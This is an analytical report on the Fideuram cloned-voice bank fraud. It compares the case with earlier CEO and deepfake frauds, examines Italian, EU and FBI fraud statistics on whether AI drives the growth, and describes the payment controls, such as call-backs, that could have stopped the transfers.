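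## How does the case compare with earlier impersonation frauds?

The Fideuram fraud follows a pattern that criminals used before voice cloning became cheap. In 2018, callers posing as a chief executive and a lawyer took $18.6 million from the Indian subsidiary of an Italian engineering group. They told its managers about a secret purchase abroad that the parent company supposedly could not fund directly. Fideuram sent about three times as much as the victim of the next-largest AI fraud described below. Some frauds without AI took larger sums, and at least two companies deceived by a fake chief executive ultimately lost more than Fideuram.

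### Four frauds that reportedly used AI

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the firm's German parent. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The executive paid, and the fraudsters called again to say that the parent had reimbursed him. When they called a third time to ask for more, he had noticed that the reimbursement had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The money went from Hungary to Mexico and other places. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole claim.

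The evidence that AI produced this voice is thin. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, according to Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes. Kirsch believed the callers had used commercial software, and when he cloned his own voice with one such program, he thought it sounded real. His test showed that a clone was possible, but a skilled German-speaking mimic could also have made the calls. Several officials nevertheless told The Wall Street Journal that the fraud was the first cybercrime they had heard of in which criminals clearly used AI.

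Ten months later, fraudsters used a familiar voice and a lawyer's emails, as the Fideuram fraudsters would. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the American court filing that made the case public. On 15 January 2020 a branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the director of his company. The caller said the company was about to buy another one and a lawyer called Martin Zelner would coordinate the purchase. The manager then received emails apparently from both men, including a letter from the director authorising Zelner to act. When Zelner asked for $35 million, the manager sent it to several accounts.

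The filing describes the person deceived as the victim company's own branch manager. The company was Japanese, and the manager worked in Hong Kong. Many retellings instead make him a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates, and Commsrisk also calls him the company's banker. The Emirates led the investigation and asked the United States for help because two payments, together worth about $416,000, had reached American accounts.

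Emirati investigators concluded that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology to imitate the director's voice. The investigators had presumably seen more evidence than the insurer's expert had in 2019, but the filing does not explain how they reached this conclusion.

The director's letter served the same purpose as the forged power of attorney that Williams describes in the fraud at Fideuram. One gang may have copied another, since the case became public in 2021. But two gangs could easily have thought of using such documents independently, because real acquisitions involve them.

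The best-documented of the four frauds was at Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. (Il Post, which compares it with Fideuram, wrongly describes the victim as a large financial institution.) An employee in Hong Kong received a message that claimed to be from the chief financial officer at the London head office. He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, and learned of the fraud only when he checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024).

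Accounts differ on how much the fraudsters talked to the employee. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes an encrypted meeting with four to six staff, along with WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one video calls. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong security secretary's written reply to a legislator, gives the police's view that the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance, using public video clips. The employee had no real exchange with anyone in it. The false finance chief gave his orders, left on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

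Arup confirmed to Fortune that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. This and the police findings make the evidence that AI was used much stronger than in the other cases. The Hong Kong government did not mention any of the money being recovered. The investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

In February 2025 a gang in Italy impersonated the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask rich business owners for money. A caller posing as an official named Giovanni Montalbano would first arrange an urgent conversation with the minister. The false Crosetto then asked for money to free Italian journalists who he falsely said had been kidnapped in the Middle East, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it within days, according to la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong*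 (2025).

Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter, believed the story. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. "It all seemed real", he said afterwards, in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The fraudsters had reportedly asked him for another million.

La Repubblica predicted that the money would be hard to recover because it seemed to have moved from the Netherlands to Hong Kong. But investigators soon found nearly €1 million in a Dutch account and blocked it, LaPresse (2025) reported. Il Giornale writes that Moratti later got almost all of it back.

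The evidence for AI in the Moratti case is limited. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) describes the voice as AI-generated. LaPresse calls it "falsified", the word Crosetto used, and L'Unione Sarda calls it simulated. None of the three mentions a technical analysis. A minister who often appears on television is also easier for a human to mimic than a private person.

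### Similar frauds without AI

The fraud on Maire Tecnimont, an Italian engineering group, most resembled the one at Fideuram. In November 2018 the head of its Indian subsidiary received emails that appeared to come from the group's chief executive. Several conference calls followed about a confidential acquisition in China, with fraudsters posing as the chief executive, a lawyer based in Switzerland and other senior figures. They said regulations prevented the group from sending the money from Italy, so the Indian company would have to pay.

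The subsidiary sent $5.6 million, $9.4 million and $3.6 million to Hong Kong within a week, and the fraudsters emptied the accounts almost immediately. The fraud came to light after the group's chairman visited India in December. Il Giornale lists the case among Italian precedents as a loss of 18 million, in a passage that otherwise uses euros. The figure probably comes from the dollar total of $18.6 million, which was worth about €16 million at the time.

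The earlier fraud already had every main element of the story told to Molesini: a secret foreign deal, an obstacle that kept the parent from paying, a lawyer who vouched for the deal, and accounts in Hong Kong. Nobody has suggested that the callers in that fraud used voice cloning, and they seem to have just acted their parts.

The main precedent for a large CEO fraud against a bank is the case of Crelan, a Belgian cooperative bank. In January 2016, Crelan announced that it had lost about €70 million to a fraud it discovered during an internal audit. It said little about how the fraud worked. Most accounts describe forged emails that appeared to come from its chief executive and asked staff to make payments, in which case the criminals did not need to imitate anyone's voice.

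The impersonation of Crosetto also had a precedent. From 2015 a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked rich people and heads of organisations for money to free hostages or pay for secret operations. Some targets had a video call with the "minister", a man in a silicone mask sitting at a desk in poor light with a French flag nearby. The gang approached more than 150 people, of whom three paid a total of about €55 million. The Aga Khan, the leader of a branch of Shia Islam, sent about €20 million, though banks froze some of it in time. The largest payment came from the Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç.

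In 2020 a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli of organising the fraud. In 2005 he had telephoned a branch manager of La Banque Postale, a French bank, pretending to be its chairman. He then posed as a secret agent and persuaded her to hand over about €358,000 in cash in the toilets of a Paris café. Like Molesini, she heard from a supposed superior and then from an outsider who confirmed the superior's story. Chikli could play both parts because she knew neither voice well enough to object.

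### What did voice cloning add?

These cases suggest that cloning helps fraudsters mainly when the victim knows the person they are imitating. The head of an Indian subsidiary might rarely speak to the group's chief executive, and most people know a defence minister only from television. An actor with a plausible manner may be enough to fool them. Molesini, by contrast, knew Nastasi personally. Without a clone, the gang would have needed a mimic who could pass for one particular Milan lawyer, or would have had to impersonate a different lawyer.

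Cloning therefore lets criminals impersonate whoever the victim would trust most, not just a distant boss or a public figure, as long as they can find a recording. Technical skill is not much of an obstacle. After the fraud at Arup, its chief information officer, Rob Greig, tried to make a real-time deepfake video of himself. It took him about 45 minutes with open-source software, he said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), though the result was not very convincing.

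The Arup case provides the best evidence that AI can change the outcome of a fraud. The employee doubted the first message until he saw what looked like his colleagues on a screen, and he might never have paid if the fraudsters had relied on messages alone. It is harder to tell what the cloned voice contributed at Fideuram, because no report describes Molesini as suspicious before the lawyer called. He might have paid after receiving only a message and well-made documents, as the staff at Crelan apparently did.

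A target who believes the voice may still doubt the request. The British executive in 2019 still accepted the voice when he became suspicious, but he refused the second payment because the promised reimbursement had not arrived and the phone number was wrong. Most of the Italian business owners on the gang's list never spoke to the false Crosetto because their secretaries would not put the call through, according to la Repubblica. Attempts in 2024 to impersonate the heads of the advertising group WPP and of Ferrari also failed, another article in Fortune (2024) reported.

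Voice cloning did not bring in more money when criminals used the same story with and without it. The gang impersonating Le Drian took about €55 million with a mask, while the one impersonating Crosetto took less than €1 million with what was reportedly an AI voice. The comparison is imperfect because the French gang worked for about two years and the Italian one only briefly before its targets went public. But it suggests that a gang's choice of victims, and the time it has before anyone raises the alarm, can matter far more than its technology.

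Documents may also matter more when the payment is large. The fraudsters in 2019 relied on phone calls and, reportedly, an email with the payment details, and got €220,000. The gang that imitated the Japanese company's director in 2020 added a lawyer and a letter of authorisation, and got about 140 times as much. People expect documents with large payments, so a fraudster who wants tens of millions probably has to produce some, however good the voice is.

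Greig described the Arup fraud as "technology-enhanced social engineering" and pointed out that nobody had compromised the company's systems. The description also fits the Fideuram fraud. The fraudsters reportedly used AI to clone one voice, but they also needed private phone numbers, a believable deal, forged papers and companies ready to receive millions.

### The figures

The table gives amounts in the original currency, with approximate values in euros at the exchange rates of the time.

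| Fraud | Year | Person deceived | Channels | Sent | Recovered | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm | 2019 | Chief executive | Phone, reportedly email | €220,000 | None reported, but the insurer paid | Weak: an expert's opinion |
| Japanese company, Hong Kong branch | 2020 | Branch manager | Phone, email | $35m (€32m) | Not known | Moderate: an official finding without details |
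| Arup, Hong Kong | 2024 | Employee | Messages, email, video | HK$200m (€24m) | None reported | Strong: police and company agree |
| Massimo Moratti | 2025 | Moratti himself | Phone | Just over €0.94m | Almost all | Limited: press descriptions |
| Fideuram | 2026 | Chairman | WhatsApp, phone, email | €95.2m | €55.7m, including frozen money | Limited: unnamed sources |
| Crelan | 2016 | Not disclosed | Reportedly email | About €70m | None reported | None |
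| False Le Drian | 2015–17 | Three wealthy victims | Phone, video | About €55m | Part | None: a silicone mask |
| Maire Tecnimont, India | 2018 | Head of subsidiary | Email, conference calls | $18.6m (€16m) | None reported | None |

Five of the eight frauds took money from a subsidiary or branch whose staff thought they were obeying the parent company or head office. The fraud on the cinema chain Pathé worked the same way. Subsidiaries are useful targets because their managers are used to receiving instructions from people they seldom meet. These managers also tend to hear late about deals the parent has negotiated in private, so a sudden request for help with one is believable.

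The recovery figures vary widely, and how quickly the fraud was discovered probably explains much of the difference. Crosetto warned Moratti immediately, and Moratti told ANSA, as quoted by L'Unione Sarda, that he thought his quick complaint had helped investigators. Fideuram discovered its fraud on the third day and recovered or froze more than half of the money, while the Arup employee kept making payments for about a week.

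### Is Fideuram the largest case?

Il Giornale calls the Fideuram fraud only the biggest of three bank frauds under investigation in Milan, and neither Reuters nor Il Post calls it the largest of its kind. Whether it is the largest depends on which frauds count as the same kind, and on whether they are ranked by the money sent or the money finally lost.

Among the frauds in the table that reportedly used AI, Fideuram's is the largest in both money sent and money lost. Fideuram sent €95 million (about $108 million), roughly three times the $35 million that the Japanese company's manager sent in 2020. But if €39.5 million stays missing, Fideuram will have lost about $45 million, less than a third more than the Japanese company, assuming that company recovered nothing.

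Fideuram also sent more than the victims of the best-known CEO frauds that didn't use AI, including Crelan and the aircraft-parts maker FACC. But both appear to have lost more in the end. Crelan lost about €70 million and FACC about €42 million. If Fideuram failed to recover the €13.1 million frozen in Portugal, its loss would exceed FACC's but remain well below Crelan's.

If the term is used broadly, there has been a larger impersonation fraud than Fideuram. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian, Evaldas Rimasauskas, sent Google and Facebook false invoices in the name of Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplied both. The two companies paid him more than $120 million. This was business email compromise, but he posed as a supplier instead of an executive. Google and Facebook recovered most of the money, so the final loss was probably smaller than Fideuram's.

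Between 1995 and 1998, the Brazilian bank Banco Noroeste lost about $242 million to a larger impersonation fraud than the one at Fideuram. Roughly $190 million of the loss was cash and the rest was interest. A Nigerian gang posed as the governor of Nigeria's central bank and persuaded Nelson Sakaguchi, a director of Banco Noroeste, to pay for a new airport in Abuja that did not exist. Sakaguchi expected a commission and believed he was dealing with a foreign official, whereas Molesini thought he was helping the head of his own group.

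Private individuals have also lost larger sums. In August 2024, callers posing as support staff from Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini stole Bitcoin worth more than $230 million from one person. The method was different, because the callers took control of the victim's accounts, but the theft also began with impersonation by phone.

The evidence therefore supports at most two narrow claims. By the amount sent, the Fideuram case may be the largest CEO fraud to have become public, and the largest publicly known fraud of any kind to have used a cloned voice. The second claim holds only if the voice was a clone, and the public evidence for that is limited.

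Any such ranking also leaves out victims who kept quiet, which is a good reason to be careful with the word "largest". Fideuram's case stayed secret for seven months, until a newspaper reported it. The British energy firm's case emerged only because an insurer spoke to reporters, and the Japanese company's only because a journalist found a court filing. Both companies are still anonymous. In 2019 Philipp Amann of Europol, the EU's police agency, told The Wall Street Journal that earlier AI attacks might have gone unreported or unrecognised.

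### What was different about Fideuram?

Fideuram is unusual among these cases because the victim was a bank. When criminals deceive an ordinary company, they also have to get the payment past the company's bank, which may ask why an engineering firm is sending millions to an unfamiliar account. Fideuram was paying out its own cash, so its finance department could send the payments without another bank checking them first.

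Like Fideuram, Crelan was a bank, and prosecutors in Milan are investigating frauds on two others in 2026. A bank is still a surprising place for the scheme to work, since it employs people to spot suspicious payments by its customers. But those people may never see payments the bank makes on its own account. Treasury departments also move large sums every day, so a transfer of €8 million or €10 million would stand out less at Fideuram than at Arup.

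The person deceived was also unusually senior. Tyler Chan, a Hong Kong police inspector, told The Standard that criminals pick employees and pose as their supervisors because subordinates generally do not interrupt a supervisor. This explains the Arup fraud well, since a recording would have failed as soon as the employee asked it a question. It fits Molesini less well, because he had run Fideuram and chaired its board. He was in a much better position than a finance clerk to call the head of the group and ask about the deal.

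Because the fraudsters deceived someone as senior as Fideuram's chairman, the finance department received a real order. Staff who checked whether it came from Molesini would have found that it did. In the Arup case, one employee received false orders and made the transfers. The heads of the British energy firm and of Tecnimont's Indian subsidiary did not chair banks, but like Molesini they had the authority to order payments.

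The choice of voice was the most original part of the scheme. In the earlier AI cases, the fraudsters imitated someone with power over the victim, or at least a minister with the authority of the state. The Fideuram fraudsters reportedly cloned the voice of an outside adviser, who had no power over Molesini and whose role was to make someone else's order believable.

The Fideuram fraudsters wrote as the boss and telephoned as the lawyer, reversing the method of 2020, when the lawyer's messages came by email and the boss's by telephone. This had some advantages for them. Molesini had worked under Messina and would probably have expected him to know about current business at the group, so a long conversation with someone posing as Messina could easily have gone wrong. A lawyer could discuss the deal and claim not to know about anything else.

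Molesini also already knew Nastasi and had his own reasons to trust him. In the earlier cases, the Japanese company's manager learned about Zelner from the same false director who vouched for him, and Tecnimont's staff apparently met their lawyer on a conference call that the fraudsters had arranged. The fraudsters who targeted Molesini needed to find out about his existing trust in Nastasi and obtain a recording of Nastasi's voice, but they did not have to build that trust themselves.

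## Are such frauds becoming more common, and is AI the reason?

Frauds like the one at Fideuram are probably becoming somewhat more common, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is weak. Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise rose by 16% in 2025, after hardly changing the year before. In Italy, the amount stolen in all digital fraud rose by 76% between 2022 and 2025, but company frauds made up less than 2% of the cases in 2025. AI has very likely helped some of these criminals, but no official figure measures how much of the growth it caused.

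### Two more frauds on banks

Within a day of the Fideuram story, Italian outlets reported that Milan prosecutors were investigating two other frauds on banks. In the larger one, a manager reportedly authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026, and investigators later recovered part of the money in Barcelona. In the other, fraudsters took about €2 million from a smaller bank, some of which turned up in Croatia. According to il Giornale, both investigations began with a complaint from the bank, have suspects and centre on cloned voices.

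Il Giornale does not name the banks and carries no comment from either. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a Corriere article, identifies the victim of the €24 million fraud as Banca Ifis, which lends mainly to businesses. La Stampa also names Ifis in its headline and describes the smaller victim only as a *Bcc*, a local cooperative bank. The identification of Ifis therefore depends on Corriere and La Stampa.

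If the victim was Ifis, the fraud was large for a bank of its size. The €24 million was three times the profit Ifis earned in the first half of 2026 (€8 million). That half-year was unusually bad, but even at the previous year's rate (€88 million in six months), Ifis would have needed about seven weeks to earn the money. Fideuram's division could earn the €95 million in about three weeks.

Il Giornale describes people approving payments because they believed false messages and calls. Zazoom's summary, *Non solo Fideuram* (2026), instead says the criminals used altered voices to get into the banks' systems. Il Giornale's account is more plausible because it explains why a manager authorised the transfers.

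In late September, prosecutors were treating the three investigations as unconnected. If they are right, at least three groups may have used this method on Italian banks. The cases would be much weaker evidence that more criminals have adopted the method if one gang was behind all three. Money from both large frauds passed through Hong Kong, but so did the proceeds of several older, unrelated frauds.

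Three cases are also too few to establish a trend. If Milan prosecutors normally saw one such fraud a year, they would still see three or more in about 8% of years by chance. The cases came to light together because reporters looked for others after the Fideuram story, and reporters may not have done the same after earlier bank frauds.

### The FBI's figures

The longest-running official count comes from the United States. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected reports from victims for 25 years, and business email compromise is one of its categories. It includes CEO fraud but also false supplier invoices and hijacked house purchases. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these complaints and losses, from which the averages follow:

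| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95bn | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77bn | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05bn | $123,000 |

Losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI rose by 10% in 2025 but were only 3% higher than in 2023, a smaller increase than that in American consumer prices over those two years. Total reported losses from online crime grew much faster, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, so the share due to business email compromise fell from 24% to 15%. Most of the headlines about record losses are about investment scams on private individuals.

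A survey of companies also points to an increase in 2025. According to the Corriere article that Zazoom excerpts, 74% of companies told the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasurers, that this kind of fraud had targeted their executives that year, up from 63% in 2024. The survey counts attempts, most of which presumably failed, and it treats a company targeted once the same as one targeted every week. But the rise is probably real, because both sources show it using different methods.

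#### One per cent labelled as AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in this report. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. AI-related losses from business email compromise were $30.3 million, according to the news site PPC Land, or 1% of that category's losses. Even if none of that $30.3 million would have been lost without AI, it would account for only 11% of the increase in business email compromise losses between 2024 and 2025.

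These figures don't measure how often criminals used AI, because analysts applied the label only when the victim mentioned AI in the complaint, according to PPC Land. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore goes too far in calling the labelled losses "confirmed". The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved, and this must be especially true of email. A victim may wonder about a strange voice on the phone, but has no reason to suspect that software wrote a polite, grammatical message.

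Victims can also wrongly blame AI for the work of a human mimic. A complaint about Fideuram would have received the AI label if the bank's lawyers had mentioned voice cloning, although the public evidence for a clone is limited. The missed cases probably far outnumber the false ones, so the true share is likely to be well above 1%. If victims recognised one use of AI in ten, the share would be about 10%.

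### What does the 76% measure?

Corriere's article on 26 September mentioned the Fideuram fraud alongside a 76% rise in digital fraud, a figure it attributed to the bank union FABI. Radiocor's *Frodi digitali*, a news-agency summary of FABI's study, had reported the figure two days earlier, before the Fideuram story broke. It is the increase in money stolen between 2022 and 2025, so it includes nothing from the Fideuram fraud. In 2025 alone, the increase was 17.4%.

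| Year | Cases | Money stolen | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,623 | €152.9m | €6,200 |
| 2023 | 26,931 | €177.3m | €6,600 |
| 2024 | 27,182 | €229.1m | €8,400 |
| 2025 | 27,085 | €269.0m | €9,900 |

The number of cases grew by only 10% over the period, so most of the rise in money lost came from a higher average loss. General inflation explains about 8 percentage points of the 76. A few very large frauds could explain more, because they can raise the average sharply. The whole increase in 2025 was €40 million, less than half of what Fideuram sent abroad in three days. Radiocor does not give the median loss, which would help show whether a few large frauds raised the average.

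FABI reworked figures from the Postal Police, the Italian force that handles cybercrime. The security writer Fortuna (2026) gives the same 27,085 cases for 2025 and notes that the police data stop on 21 December. An infographic from the consumer cooperative Unicoop Firenze (2026) gives a later police total of 27,619. If the figure for 2024 covered a full year, the slight fall in cases that Radiocor reports for 2025 was in fact a slight rise.

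Few of the cases in the same infographic resemble the Fideuram fraud. The police recorded 8,794 online shopping scams, 5,967 scams involving false trading platforms, and 425 frauds on companies, the category that includes CEO fraud. Company frauds made up 1.5% of the total. They probably account for a larger share of the money lost, since companies can pay more than shoppers, but the infographic gives no amounts by type.

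Online scams also seem to have driven the growth. The consumer association Consumerismo (2026) attributes €114.4 million of the 2022 total to online scams and €38.5 million to computer fraud. For 2024, its figures are €181 million and €48.1 million. By this breakdown, online scams accounted for 87% of the increase. FABI (2025) swaps the two labels for 2024, but this looks like a slip, given how many of the police cases concern shopping and trading.

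The 76% is therefore a reliable measure of what the police recorded, but it doesn't show whether more Italian companies are falling for fake chief executives. To find that out, a journalist would need to compare the 425 with the equivalent figures for earlier years.

### What do banks' own reports show?

Police figures depend on victims reporting the fraud. The Bank of Italy instead uses reports that banks and other payment companies must submit every six months. *Rapporto sulle operazioni di pagamento fraudolente in Italia* (Ardizzi, Figoli and colleagues, 2026) lists 31,900 fraudulent transfers in the second half of 2025, worth €88.7 million. That was about €2 in every €100,000 transferred, a rate that had stayed stable.

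Although the rate has been stable, the method has changed. The Bank of Italy distinguishes payments that a criminal makes without the customer's consent from *manipulation of the payer*, in which a criminal deceives the customer into making the payment. Manipulation rose from 58% of the value of fraudulent transfers in the first half of 2025 to 72% in the second. It is the official category closest to the deception of Molesini, but it also includes pensioners who believe they are talking to their bank.

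These statistics cover retail payments and probably don't include transfers from a bank's own treasury. The €95 million in the Fideuram case is more than the combined value of all the fraudulent transfers that Ardizzi and colleagues counted in six months, so including it would have more than doubled their total. The average fraudulent transfer they counted was €2,784, while Fideuram's 11 payments averaged about €8.6 million.

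Fraud has grown faster in Europe as a whole. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. In its 2025 assessment of organised crime, Europol expected online fraud to outgrow other serious crime because AI was accelerating it. This was a forecast based on analysts' judgement, not a count of cases.

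### The case for AI

AI could increase this kind of fraud by making it cheaper to commit, making the imitation more convincing, or removing the language barrier. Each of these should affect the figures differently.

Researching a company and writing convincing messages used to take a skilled person days. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the American figures, describes how chat tools let criminals quickly produce emails with the tone and vocabulary of a particular company's leaders. If each attempt takes less work, criminals should make more attempts and find smaller victims worth targeting. The FBI's figures fit this, because complaints rose while the average loss fell, but the same would happen if small firms had become more willing to complain.

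Better imitations should raise the proportion of attempts that succeed, but none of the official sources here publishes a success rate for executive impersonation, so this prediction remains untested. AI may also speed up criminals' research into a company, though they could already prepare well without it. The Polizia di Stato describes a CEO fraud in which an employee sent more than €1 million abroad, and explains that such criminals study the social media accounts of executives and staff to learn how a company works. Its account does not mention AI.

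A rough comparison with the United States gives no support to the idea that fraud has grown in Italy mainly because chatbots removed the language barrier. Foreign gangs once needed an accomplice who wrote good Italian, and clumsy messages gave many of them away. A chatbot now writes fluent Italian for almost nothing. English-speaking countries had less of a language barrier to begin with, so if this were the main cause, fraud should have grown faster in Italy than in the United States. Between 2023 and 2025, though, the money stolen in FABI's series grew by 52%, while all losses reported to the FBI grew by 67%. The comparison is only rough because the two series count different things.

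The telephone evidence also counts against voice cloning as the cause of the trend. *Sicurezza e Frodi in Banca* (Trinchera, 2025), a report on fraud against Italian banks' customers, found that the value of attempted fraud had more than doubled compared with 2023, but that criminals were using telephone channels less often to make the first contact. Widespread cloning should have made calls more attractive to them. But the fraudsters who deceived Molesini started with WhatsApp and telephoned later, so a count of first contacts would have missed their call.

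### Other explanations

Fraud was growing quickly before voice cloning became cheap. Daminelli and Fiorito (2025), a paper on computer fraud in Italian law, cites police data showing that cases doubled between 2018 and 2022 and that the sums stolen grew even faster. The chatbots that criminals now use became widely available only at the end of that period. Whatever caused the earlier growth, perhaps more online payments and more use of phones in daily life, may well still be contributing. Some of the largest CEO frauds also happened during or before that period, including the €70 million loss at Crelan in 2016.

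Better security has probably pushed criminals towards deception too. European rules require *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments, meaning customers must confirm them with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. A stolen password is no longer enough, so criminals have more reason to persuade the customer to cooperate. Trinchera reports that 99 in 100 completed frauds had passed this check. Stronger security could explain the rise in manipulation even without voice cloning.

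Recorded fraud can rise simply because victims report more of it. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses in the United States at a record $15.9 billion a year and cites estimates of the true total that exceed $500 billion, which would mean that victims report about 3.2% of their losses. If they reported 4%, the official total would rise by about a quarter with no increase in fraud. Companies have a reason to report more, because those that complain quickly have a fair chance of getting some money back. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money, and in 2025 it saved 58% of the $1.16 billion in the cases it took on.

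#### Figures from firms that sell defences

Many of the most alarming numbers come from companies with products to sell. In a survey by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, 93% of Italian respondents had seen more attempts at fraud and 85% said their bank's losses had risen over the past year, according to Radiocor's *Agenti AI*. Even an honest survey of people who manage fraud for a living may mislead, because they are likely to notice growth and have an interest in protecting their budgets.

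BioCatch's loss figures are hard to reconcile with official ones. In its survey, 43% of Italian respondents said their bank lost more than $10 million a year to fraud, including 17% who said more than $25 million, 5% more than $50 million and 3% more than $100 million. Even if each bank lost only the minimum consistent with the answer given, the average is $9.6 million per respondent, or about €8.4 million. At that average, ten different banks would lose more than the Bank of Italy's data imply for all Italian payment companies together, which is at most about €78 million a year because customers bear most losses on transfers. The gap may arise partly because several respondents work at the same large bank, or because BioCatch counts loan fraud and other losses that the official data leave out. Either way, the survey cannot be used to estimate a national total.

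Vendors also tend to credit AI whether attacks rise or fall. BitMat's *Cybercrime* (2026) covers a study by ThreatLabz, the research arm of the security company Zscaler, which found that phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) had fallen for the second year running. According to the article's headline, attacks are fewer but more effective because of AI. ThreatLabz counted 413,524 websites generated by AI, but that doesn't measure how many people the sites fooled. If vendors treat both a rise and a fall in attacks as evidence that AI is helping criminals, the number of attacks can't count against that claim.

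### What data would separate the explanations?

The share of frauds that involve AI has to be measured separately from the share that AI causes. A gang with a fluent Italian speaker might use a chatbot to save an hour of typing, but would have committed the fraud anyway. That fraud involved AI, but AI didn't cause it. As criminals adopt the same office tools as everyone else, the share of frauds that involve AI will approach 100%, regardless of how many AI causes.

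To measure how often AI is involved, police could have specialists check a random sample of cases for AI use in the messages, recordings and seized devices, instead of relying on what the victims noticed. Even a few hundred cases checked this way would be more informative than the FBI's 22,364 labels.

The most useful way to test whether AI is the reason is to compare frauds that voice cloning can make easier with frauds that it can't. If, to invent an example, frauds with a call in a familiar voice rose by 60% over three years while frauds with only a forged supplier invoice rose by 20%, cloning would be a good explanation for most of the 40-point gap, because better reporting and the growth of online payments should affect both kinds about equally. This comparison would miss the help that chatbots give to people who forge invoices. Comparing countries by language could show some of that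 help, if their police forces used the same categories.

Researchers would also need the number of failed attempts to calculate the success rate. If AI mainly makes fraud cheaper to carry out, attempts should rise and the success rate should stay flat or fall. If it mainly makes fraud more convincing, the success rate should rise. More reporting to the police would increase police figures but leave banks' internal records unchanged.

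Some of these data probably already exist for frauds on banks themselves, because banks must report losses to their supervisors even when they don't tell the police or the press. The European Central Bank could publish, without naming anyone, how many of the banks it supervises lost money each year to someone impersonating an executive, how much they lost and whether the fraud involved a phone call. Those figures would have included Fideuram's loss even though the bank kept silent about it for seven months.

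## Which checks could have stopped the payments?

A call to Carlo Messina on the number Molesini already had would almost certainly have stopped the fraud before any money left Fideuram. A second approver would have helped only if they had checked the deal with Intesa instead of taking Molesini's word for it. Staff training and software that detects cloned voices, two popular remedies, would probably have helped much less. Fideuram has not publicly described how it approves its own payments, so it may have required some of the better checks but skipped them.

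### What is known about Fideuram's controls

According to il Giornale, the finance director carried out the payments on the chairman's instruction, and the bank's internal controls then raised the alarm.

Much of what matters is not public:

- how much the head of treasury could send without anyone else's approval;
- who entered each of the 11 transfers and who released it;
- whether payments to new foreign payees needed extra approval;
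- whether the bank's rules required anyone to confirm such an order by telephone;
- whether anyone in the department objected.

This silence is normal. PwC's *Commercial Banking Fraud Survey* notes that defrauded businesses can be less willing to share how criminals got past their controls. A bank also has good reason to keep its payment limits secret, since criminals would otherwise ask for amounts just below them.

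Monday's payment, the first in Williams's list, was €4.98 million. The fraudsters may have known or guessed that Fideuram had a €5 million approval limit and asked for slightly less, though the amount could also be a coincidence. The later payments were much larger, so if there was such a limit, either someone with more authority approved them or nobody enforced it.

### What the law requires

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have clear lines of responsibility and adequate internal controls. Banks must also manage *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. This includes rare but severe events, so a bank can't ignore a type of fraud just because it has never suffered one.

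The Bank of Italy's Circular 285 of 2013 has more detailed rules, which set out three levels of control. The department that does the work checks it first, for example by having a second employee compare a payment with its paperwork. Risk managers and compliance staff set limits and monitor whether the department keeps to them. Internal auditors then examine whether the whole arrangement works. The circular also requires *separation of duties*, meaning that no one person should control a transaction from beginning to end.

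The circular gives a bank's chairman a non-executive role and bars him from managing the bank, even informally. The head of treasury therefore had grounds to question an order from Molesini, the chairman, to move the bank's cash.

These rules leave most of the details to each bank, so Fideuram could largely decide for itself who had to check a €10 million payment. They don't set an amount above which someone must make a phone call, for example. EU law is more specific about the prices of financial instruments. Someone independent of the people who benefit from the trading must check them regularly, for example to see whether a trader has overstated the value of a bond. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Half yearly report* (2026) describes a three-level process for doing this.

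Under the EU formula in force since 2025, the capital a bank must hold against operational risk depends on its income, not its past losses. The fraud therefore would not have raised Fideuram's requirement automatically, although a supervisor can demand more capital from a bank with weak controls.

### Calling Messina

In a *call-back*, the person who receives an instruction contacts the supposed sender on a number or channel already known to be theirs. Williams reports that the WhatsApp message came from an unfamiliar number. A la Repubblica headline, reproduced in Zazoom's *Truffa da 36 milioni al presidente di Fideuram* (2026), gives this some support by referring to a false Messina number. A call to the number Molesini already had would have reached the real Messina, who knew nothing about the deal.

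This check works however good the imitation is, because the fraudsters don't choose who answers. The confidentiality agreement did not prevent it, since Molesini could hardly have broken the agreement by talking to the man he believed had asked for the money.

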